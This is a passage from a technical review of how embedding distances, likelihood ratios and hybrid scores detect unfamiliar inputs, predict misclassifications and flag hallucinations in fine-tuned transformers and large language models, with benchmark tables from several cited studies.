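| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Training | Accuracy, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 10 | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, epoch 1 | FPR95, epoch 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroups, RTE | Cross-entropy | 79.1% | 85.8% | 0% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
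| Newsgroups, RTE | Task-adaptive | 80.7% | 86.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| Newsgroups, RTE | Contrastive | 76.3% | 86.2% | 0% | 18.0% | 24.8% |
| Film reviews, excerpts | Cross-entropy | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% |

The decline is specific to distance-based scores. For cross-entropy on newsgroups, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.757 to 0.833 over the same ten epochs, but stayed well below the Mahalanobis score's 0.945.

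Some of the loss occurs in RoBERTa's classification head, which has a dense layer between the encoder and the logits. This layer resembles the BERT pooler that SNGP normalizes, but it starts from random weights. After cross-entropy training, FPR95 on RTE was 28.5% with embeddings taken before this layer and 37.3% with embeddings taken after it. For the two kinds of film review, the figures were 61.8% and 73.8%. Normalizing this layer in the same way might recover the difference, but it could not undo the larger loss in the encoder, which BERT-SNGP leaves unconstrained.

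### Ways to keep both abilities

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, but its value depends on the task. On film reviews, accuracy had reached its final level after one epoch, so stopping there avoided more than half of the rise in FPR95 without reducing accuracy. On newsgroups, stopping cross-entropy training after one epoch reduced accuracy by almost seven points and lowered FPR95 only from 28.5% to 22.1%, still far above the frozen model's 0%.

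Training only the output layer on top of a frozen encoder keeps the original distances exactly, but it produces a poor classifier. On newsgroups, it reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 86% after 10.

Contrastive losses are meant to give each class a compact region and leave more room for unfamiliar texts. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) proposed one such loss, and Uppaal and colleagues included it in their comparison on newsgroups. With the Mahalanobis score, its FPR95 was only 0.5% on both captions and CLINC150 requests, far better than other fine-tuning. But it was 31.2% on RTE and 38.3% on news items, worse than plain cross-entropy. With the nearest-neighbour score, it was 85.1% on captions, so the method evidently works much better with the Mahalanobis score. The frozen model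 did at least as well on every pair.

A developer can also keep both copies of the model and use the fine-tuned one to classify. Each copy gets a novelty score and a threshold that accepts 97.5% of familiar texts, and the system flags a text if either score is above its threshold. At least 95% of familiar texts pass both tests. The frozen copy should catch texts from other sources, and the fine-tuned copy should catch a good part of the unseen topics. Every input needs a second pass through an encoder, which adds little computation for a model the size of RoBERTa-base but a considerable amount for a large language model. This arrangement does not meet the original goal of SNGP, which was a single set of embeddings with all the right distances.

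### Large language models as detectors

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison with Meta's LLaMA language models, using the embedding of each text's last token. To test detection of unknown intents, they treated half of the intents in each of CLINC150's banking and travel domains as familiar and the other half as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for a cosine-based score.

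| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | 7B, frozen | 13B, frozen | 30B, frozen | 65B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review excerpts | Other sources | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Newsgroup posts | Other sources | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Half the banking intents | The other half | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Half the travel intents | The other half | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

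As with RoBERTa, frozen embeddings distinguished between sources almost perfectly. They also did better than might be expected within one domain, where the largest frozen model came close to the smallest fine-tuned one. On travel requests, FPR95 was 73.8% for the frozen 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the frozen 65-billion-parameter model. This is the best evidence that pretraining at a large enough scale can teach models to distinguish topics as well as sources. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Barkley and colleagues also found frozen embeddings effective in much smaller Qwen3 models, with film reviews as the reference set.

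The results also show that fine-tuning does not always ruin the distances. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA to write the class name after the text, using low-rank adapters on the attention layers. On newsgroups this gave 94.4% accuracy, and FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score rose only from 0% to 0.3%. When they replaced the model's output layer with a new classifier, detection got worse during training, as it had with RoBERTa. This may be because the pretrained output layer already has weights for the words in the class names, so the layers below it need to change less than when a new classifier is trained from scratch. The adapters may also help, because at rank 16 they confine the change in each matrix to 16 directions. They don't limit the size of that change, however, so they are not a Lipschitz constraint.

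Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute LLaMA's strength to more evenly spread embeddings. The average cosine between two CLINC150 requests was 0.47 in the 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings lie in a very narrow cone. This can't be the whole explanation, because frozen RoBERTa-large still reached an AUROC of 0.998 on newsgroups with the cosine score in their own tests. LLaMA also did better on banking intents after fine-tuning with the Mahalanobis score, 0.958 against 0.821, and that score doesn't change when the same vector is added to every embedding. LLaMA's embeddings appear to hold more information about the intents, whichever distance is used. Fine-tuned RoBERTa misclassified most questions about bills as questions about a bank balance. LLaMA usually told them apart, although it still misclassified "what is the balance on my bills".

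With a pretrained model, the cosine score worked with very few examples. After fine-tuning on one example per class, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 on newsgroups and about 0.91 on the two sets of intents. The Mahalanobis score was at 0.5 in that setting, because a class with a single member has no spread to estimate. Numerical precision also mattered. Storing the frozen model's weights as 8-bit integers lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on film-review excerpts from 0.991 to 0.955, while 16-bit numbers made almost no difference.

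### Using the change that fine-tuning makes

Instead of protecting the pretrained model from fine-tuning, one can compare the model before and after. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text x by the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to it:

S(x) = p(x) under the pretrained model / p(x) under the fine-tuned model

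The method divides a text's probability under the pretrained model by its probability under the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning makes texts like the training data more probable, which lowers the ratio, but it raises the probability of unfamiliar texts only slightly or reduces it, so their ratio is higher. The method needs no class labels or embeddings. Like the relative Mahalanobis score, it subtracts a broad background model's score for the text, in this case on a logarithmic scale.

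The subtraction matters because a language model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, so long texts always get low probabilities. For example, a familiar newsgroup post of 300 tokens can get a lower probability than an unfamiliar film-review excerpt of 20 tokens.

| Text | Log-probability per token, pretrained | Per token, fine-tuned | Total, fine-tuned | Log of the ratio |
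| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup post, 300 tokens | −3.3 | −3.0 | −900 | −90 |
| Film excerpt, 20 tokens | −4.5 | −4.6 | −92 | +2 |

Total probability makes the excerpt look far more familiar than the post, but the ratio ranks them correctly. In the actual test on these two sources, raw probabilities from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

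On requests to software assistants, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared the ratio with their own replication of Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method, which uses the intent labels. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Ratio | Mahalanobis, with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

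The gap on CLINC150 is large, with an FPR95 of 38.4% for the ratio and 9.2% for the Mahalanobis score. The 13-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues think the gap is due to the dataset's 150 intents, because labels carry more information when there are many classes. If so, a general language model, even one much larger than BERT, did not replace what a small encoder learned from labelled examples of the task.

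They also tried the ratio on question answering, with models fine-tuned for mathematics, law or medicine. Questions are often too short to show whether they are unfamiliar. With competition mathematics as the familiar data, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 on questions about encyclopedia passages. They therefore computed the ratio on the fine-tuned model's answer instead. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, a mathematics model performs an irrelevant calculation, which shows that the question is unfamiliar. The ratio for the answer reached 0.638 on the same questions, and 0.908 when the familiar data was legal. It was the only version that never fell below 0.5 in the six comparisons in the main text, but it is far less reliable than the newsgroup results suggest.

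### Are the tests too easy?

The AUROC of 0.008 shows a weakness in the benchmark as well as in raw probabilities. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.992. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer than film-review excerpts. A rule that flagged short texts would therefore probably separate this pair about as well as the frozen RoBERTa did. On RTE, the raw score's AUROC was 0.063, or 0.937 when reversed.

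Length alone need not explain the frozen RoBERTa model's performance. Full-length IMDB reviews are also long, yet the model recognized 98.8% of them as unlike newsgroup posts. However, this was the only one of the seven sets on which it made any errors at the threshold, which suggests that length may play some part. IMDB reviews and SST-2 excerpts also differ sharply in both length and writing, since ordinary filmgoers wrote the reviews and professional critics wrote the excerpts. The frozen model failed on the news pair, the only pair in which both sides come from the same source and share a format and style. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens and repeating the comparison would be an easy way to test how much of the near-perfect performance depends on length.

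LLaMA's results on banking and travel intents are much stronger evidence for pretraining, because short requests written by the same crowd workers contain few clues of that kind. However, the results cover only two domains of one dataset, and the frozen models, with up to 30 billion parameters, still accepted 42% to 74% of the unknown requests as known when using the cosine score.

Another doubt is that the encoder may already have seen many texts like the OOD ones during pretraining. RTE, for example, draws on news and Wikipedia, and RoBERTa's pretraining data includes both. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that pretraining corpora are now so large that it is hard to say what a model has not seen. The tests are still valid, because the task defines what counts as familiar, but they mostly measure how well a model separates kinds of text it already knows. They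 may therefore overstate how well it would handle a kind of text missing from its pretraining.

An experiment on spam hints at what happens then. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on legitimate text messages only, the likelihood ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for raw probability. They attribute this to spammers deliberately misspelling words to get past filters, which makes the messages unlike the ordinary language that the pretrained model is supposed to represent. The result may not carry over to embedding distances, which depend less directly on that model.

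The case for spectral normalization is strongest where no suitable pretrained model exists, as with the bacterial gene sequences in the SNGP experiments, though the benefit there was small.

### What would settle the question

If pretraining replaces an explicit distance constraint, spectral normalization should help a network trained from scratch but have no effect on a pretrained one. Testing for this interaction requires an experiment that covers every combination of pretraining, spectral normalization and output layer type.

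Liu and colleagues' BERT ablation varies the constraint and the head, but always uses a pretrained encoder. Adding the constraint to a GP head helped BERT more than it helped any of their image networks, which were not pretrained. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining made the constraint unnecessary. But the data differ, the constraint covered only the pooler in BERT, and uneven tuning may have inflated the gain.

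A full version of the experiment would be feasible at the size of BERT-base. Two starting points (random or pretrained weights), two spectral normalization settings and two heads make eight models, or 80 training runs with ten repeats each.

- **Where the constraint applies.** It should cover the encoder as well as the pooler, since most of the damage in RoBERTa occurred in the encoder. To avoid capping pretrained weights abruptly, the experimenters would have to pretrain a constrained encoder, or penalize the growth of the weights during fine-tuning.
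- **How the models score novelty.** Applying the same Mahalanobis score to all eight would show what happened to the embeddings. The models' own confidence would show what the head made of them.
- **Which texts count as unfamiliar.** The test needs both new sources, matched for length, and new classes from the same source, because fine-tuning moves the two results in opposite directions and an average could hide both.

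The main difficulty is that a transformer trained from random weights on only 15,000 requests will classify them less accurately than a pretrained one, so a gap in detection could reflect generally poor features. BERT checkpoints from different points in pretraining would allow a graded comparison. If pretraining makes the constraint unnecessary, the gain from spectral normalization should shrink steadily from the earliest checkpoint to the last.

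## Does distance from the training data predict wrong answers?

Distance from the training data only sometimes predicts wrong answers. It helps most when the inputs are a mix of familiar and unfamiliar examples and the model does worse on the unfamiliar ones. It usually works better combined with the model's own probabilities than alone.

A novelty detector estimates whether an input is unfamiliar, but users usually want to know whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out the words that contain the answer.

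- **Familiar but ambiguous.** A Wikipedia passage gives dates for both an armistice and a peace treaty, and the question is "When did the war end?" Everything about the text resembles the training data, so its distance is small, but the model may pick the wrong date.
- **Unfamiliar but easy.** A chat log contains the message "Priya's train gets in at six", and the question is "When does Priya's train arrive?" The training data contains no chat logs, so the distance is large, but the model only has to copy the answer.

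Researchers study the second problem, predicting errors, as selective prediction. The system answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers.

### Question answering on mixed sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT-base on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions in each of four other question-answering datasets, and 18% of those in a fifth. A system that refused every question from a new source would therefore discard many correct answers.

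They trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict the first one's errors.

1. Take 1,600 SQuAD questions that the first model has not seen and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets.
2. Record whether the first model answers each question correctly.
3. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict this from seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities.
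4. Test the system on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from yet another dataset, which neither model has seen.

The table gives the share of questions each method could answer at a fixed accuracy, averaged over all 20 choices of datasets.

| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector of unfamiliar sources | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
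| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both sources | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of errors | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The detector in the first row had the same features, training data and type of model as the full calibrator, but it was trained to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. This change alone lowered coverage from 56.1% to 37.9%.

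Even a detector that perfectly identified each question's source would not match the calibrator. Given the accuracies above, if it accepted SQuAD questions first, in random order, it could answer about 51% of questions at 80% accuracy. It could not reach 90% accuracy because it would not distinguish correct SQuAD answers from wrong ones.

This experiment compares two goals but does not test embedding distances, because the detector did not use them. A distance score also varies within a source, so it might catch some errors there.

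Knowing a question's source still helps in interpreting the model's confidence. When the maximum softmax probability was 0.6, the model answered about 80% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 45% of questions from other sources, so no single threshold suited both. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all came from other sources, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the maximum softmax probability. Removing passage length from the calibrator's features lowered coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.7%, probably in part because length helps to identify the source. Removing the probabilities lowered coverage to 24.6%.

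A later version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage does not answer, and a model that must always pick words from the passage gets all of these wrong. Kamath and colleagues used low confidence to flag these questions, and their calibrator scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always making the more common choice. A distance score would probably struggle too, because these questions closely resemble answerable ones.

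The labels for wrong answers are also imperfect. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors on trivia questions and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or differed from the expected answer only in where they started or stopped.

### Misclassification by fine-tuned transformers

Distance can also predict errors on data from the same source as the training set. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter relative of BERT, on three classification tasks. They also used it to find names of people, places and organizations in news text, which requires labeling every token.

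The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better. The scale depends on the dataset, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Paraphrases | Film reviews | Grammar | Names, per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| SNGP | 14.5 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
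| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |

On the three classification tasks, the Mahalanobis score beat the softmax and came close to an ensemble with a fraction of the computation. One likely reason is that the Mahalanobis score measures distance to the nearest class mean. A text that falls between two classes is far from both means, so the score can be high for an ambiguous text as well as an unfamiliar one.

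Vazhentsev and colleagues write that the Mahalanobis score brought an improvement on every dataset, but in their results it did worse than the softmax at labelling individual tokens. SNGP did far worse still, and they suggest this is because it was designed to classify whole inputs.

The evidence for spectral normalization is weak. It was applied to one linear layer in the classification head, and the encoder was left unconstrained. On the classification tasks, it improved the Mahalanobis results by 0.3, 1.3 and 1.7, but results varied between training runs by about 1.3, 2.6 and 1.5 without normalization and by up to 3.6 with it. According to the paper's formula, the score uses the normalized layer's output directly, so rescaling alone cannot change the score and any benefit must come from the effect on training. With the softmax, normalization made the grammar result much worse, at 81.3.

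In practice, the choice of score can matter less than the table suggests. If a person correctly labels the 20% of paraphrase pairs the model is least certain about, overall accuracy rises from 88.4% to 94.7% with the softmax and to 95.2% with the best Mahalanobis variant. If the person labels 40%, accuracy rises to 96.8% and 98.5%, respectively.

### A hybrid rule for unfamiliar and ambiguous texts

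People disagree about many of the texts that a toxic-comment classifier has to label. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) proposed HUQ, which combines a distance with class probabilities. The version below uses the Mahalanobis score as the distance and measures ambiguity as 1 minus the maximum softmax probability.

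HUQ converts both measures to ranks in a reference collection, because their scales differ. It then follows one of three rules:

- If the distance is small and the ambiguity is not extreme, the score is the text's ambiguity rank among nearby texts only.
- If the distance is small but the ambiguity is extreme, the score is the ambiguity rank among all texts.
- If the distance is not small, the score is (1 − α) × distance rank + α × ambiguity rank, with both ranks taken among all texts.

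Suppose the collection has 1,000 texts, of which 200 count as nearby, and α is 0.5.

| New text | Distance rank | Ambiguity rank | HUQ score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby and clear | not used | 60 of 200 | 60 |
| Nearby and very ambiguous | not used | 980 of 1,000 | 980 |
| Far away but clear | 950 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 625 |

A clear text close to the training data cannot score above 200 here, so the system would rarely send it to a person. The distant text gets a moderate score because a model can still classify some unfamiliar texts correctly.

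Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α and the two thresholds on held-out data. Their search apparently counted at most a fifth of the training texts as nearby. If so, the weighted average determines most scores, and the switch between rules affects relatively few texts.

HUQ with the Mahalanobis score beat both of the scores it combines on six of eight datasets, for ELECTRA and for BERT. Some of these wins were negligible, such as 896.3 against 896.7 for BERT on hateful tweets. More importantly, combining the scores protects against choosing the wrong one, as these ELECTRA results show. Lower values are again better.

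| Score | Toxic comments (ParaDetox) | Newsgroup posts | Implicit hate speech | Product reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 27.2 | 433 | 380 | 3,529 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.8 | 436 | 386 | 4,693 |
| HUQ | 11.3 | 383 | 386 | 3,551 |

The Mahalanobis score was much better than the softmax on toxic comments and much worse on product reviews. HUQ came close to the better of the two or beat it in every column. HUQ adds less than 5% to prediction time, while the deep ensemble adds 400%.

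HUQ gained least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that most errors in those cases come from unfamiliar texts, which distance already handles well. The product reviews don't fit this explanation. They were the easiest of the eight datasets to tell apart from their training data, yet distance alone did far worse on them than the softmax.

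Later work on text classification also combines these ideas. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) studies Mahalanobis and hybrid scores, among other measures, under noise, and *GCUL* (2026) adds a separate class for ambiguous texts. Ambiguity may also make errors by large generative models harder to predict. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst ones first. When the probability of the whole answer was used to score answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the baseline ratio was 0.738 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.483 on AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions. The two question sets also differ in ways other than ambiguity.

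### Translation and summarization

A translation or summary has no class probabilities, and its quality is a matter of degree. The usual measure of confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens it writes, on average.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity is a poor sign of novelty. They fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC articles and gave it texts from other sources. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so using perplexity to detect the CNN and Daily Mail articles gave an AUROC of 0.424, worse than guessing.

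Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, and an unfamiliar input can still lead to a predictable output. The model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". If it assigns this stock phrase high probability, perplexity is low even though the summary is useless.

They instead computed relative Mahalanobis scores, which subtract the distance to a broad background set. For the input score, they averaged the encoder's final embeddings over all tokens and used general web text as the background. For the output score, they averaged the decoder's embeddings and fitted the familiar distribution to human-written summaries and the background to summaries the model wrote for web pages. The output score therefore also reflects flaws typical of generated text.

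| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, input | Relative, input | Relative, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

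A classifier trained to tell familiar embeddings from background ones did even better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997 on inputs. But it scored other news and casual conversations similarly, while the relative Mahalanobis scores for other news fell between those for familiar text and conversations. This distinction is useful if the model can still summarize other news reasonably well.

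The test of whether distance predicts quality used human ratings from 1 to 5 for summaries and an automatic quality measure for English-to-French translations. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with quality. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. Signs are reversed where necessary so that higher is always better.

| Score | Summaries, familiar source | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
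| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

For summaries of BBC articles, the correlation between distance and quality was 0.053, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 100 rated summaries. Distance predicted quality well when all sources were pooled, probably because both distance and average quality differed between sources. Perplexity predicted quality better than distance on BBC articles, but its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on chat conversations.

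The combined score, which adds each text's percentile ranks on perplexity and distance, was the best of the four on mixed data. On familiar summaries, however, a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary did better, at 0.337. For translation, distance alone beat perplexity alone only when the system abstained on more than 65% of inputs.

Legal texts illustrate how a model can translate well even when the source is new. The relative Mahalanobis score on the input failed to detect these texts as new, with an AUROC of 0.389. But they shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them better than the other new sources. A system that abstained on them because they were new would have withheld good translations.

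### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more general objection. They argue that a distance score measures whether an input's embedding is far from the training embeddings, which is different from whether the input comes from another distribution. They describe two ways in which this difference causes errors:

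- **The embeddings overlap.** They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Dogs landed among the cats, an example of feature collapse, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.
- **Irrelevant directions hide the difference.** Choosing the best principal components for a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice for one set made detection of others worse, and a developer cannot know in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive.

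To estimate how much the embeddings overlap, researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings and measured its remaining error. For a very large pretrained image model, the error was still above 5% on the hardest test. Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method using the same embeddings is too strong, because a Mahalanobis score can draw curved boundaries, which may separate embeddings that no flat boundary can.

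Most of their evidence comes from images. Their main test on text used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 92% of pairs from two other datasets. The scores were based on the model's predicted probabilities, so the result does not show that embedding distances fail on text. One of the datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of its pairs correctly, in which case accepting them would be reasonable.

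Distances can still be useful even if much of this objection is right. Pretrained language models have learned from far more than the task's labels, and frozen encoders separate many sources well. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer also doesn't need to know which distribution the input came from. The distance only has to improve error prediction, as it did in the combined scores for summaries and translations. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves recommend deciding first whether a model should handle a changed input or flag it.

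This reply works when the model could give a correct answer, as with a familiar kind of question from a new source, but not when the input belongs to a new class whose embeddings overlap with those of a known one. If a network trained on cats but not dogs confidently labels a dog as a cat, the distance is small and the probability is high, so a hybrid score also misses the error. The same problem arises when a chatbot that can only send text messages receives a request to read one.

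Adding a class for everything else helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. The calibrator for question answering also improved most when its extra training questions resembled the new ones, although it beat the softmax for every combination of datasets.

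### Distance from solved problems

Distance can bear more directly on whether an answer is wrong when it is measured from a reference set other than the training data. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's response with the model's own correct responses to variants of the same problem.

They used templates for word problems in arithmetic, finance and engineering. One template asks how long a cook needs to peel and fry some food. If she peels 5 shrimps a minute and fries 20 at a time in 8 minutes, then 100 shrimps take 20 minutes to peel and 40 to fry. Changing the numbers, the name or the food gives a new variant with the same logic. The score has three steps:

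1. Collect 200 correct responses by the model to other variants of the problem.
2. Average the embeddings of each response's tokens, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and fit a normal distribution to the 200 averages.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new response from that distribution.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, on 100,000 variants per dataset.

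| Score on the response | Arithmetic | Finance | Engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the closest correct one. It predicted errors almost as well as the Mahalanobis score, so a lot of the signal is visible in the text. Medium distances typically went with small arithmetic slips, and large ones often went with solutions that had gone badly wrong. Scores computed from the question alone generally predicted errors less well.

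Mondorf and colleagues then searched for variants with large distances. On arithmetic problems, these variants lowered the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 9.0% relative to the original problems, while the same number of random variants lowered it by 2.2%. The search scores responses the model has already written, so it finds failures directly and does not show that the questions themselves are hard.

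The method suits this kind of testing better than everyday use because it needs a few hundred variants of each problem, all with known answers. Someone who could generate those for a user's question could usually compute the answer to the question itself.

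## Can embedding distances detect hallucinations in large language models?

Embedding distances can help detect hallucinations, but mainly in a detector trained on graded answers. Without that training, they often predict errors worse than the probability a model assigns to its own answer. How much they add depends on the model, the kind of question and how well the detector already uses the text of the answer.

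*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is factually wrong or that the supplied context does not support. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world or invents new ones. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the prompt, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. If a company report gives revenue as £3 million and a summary says £5 million, the summary is unfaithful even if the report is mistaken.

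Distance scores for classifiers do not carry over directly to detecting hallucinations in large language models. Researchers can measure distance from the few thousand texts used to fine-tune a classifier, but a large language model's pretraining data is vast and usually secret. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, add that a model would probably do poorly on parts of that data, so an answer close to it could still be wrong. An answer also has many tokens, and a single wrong date can make an otherwise ordinary paragraph inaccurate.

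Vazhentsev and colleagues replace the training data with model answers known to be correct, so the score measures how much a new answer differs from them.

### Token distances, step by step

Their main method, SATRMD, combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the model.

1. Have the model answer a set of training questions, and grade the answers. For short answers, multiple choice and mathematics, a correct answer has to match the reference exactly. For longer texts, it needs a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a model that rates factual agreement with a reference.
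2. Divide the questions into two parts. From the first part, take the embedding of every token in the correct answers, and compute a mean and a covariance matrix for each layer.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each answer gets 32 numbers.
4. Subtract the same averages computed against a background set, which consists of all the tokens the model generates for a broad range of prompts.
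5. Reduce the 32 numbers to ten principal components, because distances at different layers are strongly correlated.
6. Fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from the ten components. The fuller version adds the sequence probability, which is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer.
7. Recompute the means and covariances from both parts of the training data.

The split in step 2 matters because reference texts get smaller distances than new ones. Step 7 may cause problems for the regression, because a larger reference set changes the scale of the distances the regression was trained on. The risk is greatest for multiple choice, where answers have at most three tokens. There, 5,000 training questions supply at most 15,000 embeddings for a matrix with 4,096 dimensions, and dropping the wrong answers reduces that number further.

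Earlier methods averaged the token embeddings first and measured one distance for the whole answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens that lie 3 standard deviations from the mean in opposite directions. Their average is exactly at the mean, so the whole answer has a distance of 0, while the average of the two token distances is 9. If both calculations use the same covariance matrix, then

average token distance = distance of the average embedding + average spread of the tokens around it

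where every term is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The token version therefore also registers how scattered an answer's tokens are.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured success with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Whole-answer distances had a PRR close to or below zero on most datasets, whichever layer they came from. They were useful only on school mathematics problems, and even there they did not beat sequence probability. Token distances did better on every dataset except a set of chat summaries, usually with embeddings from the middle layers. Restricting the reference set to correct answers also raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

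### Results on two models

The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. "Distances" means the regression on the ten components alone.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Distances | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
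| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |

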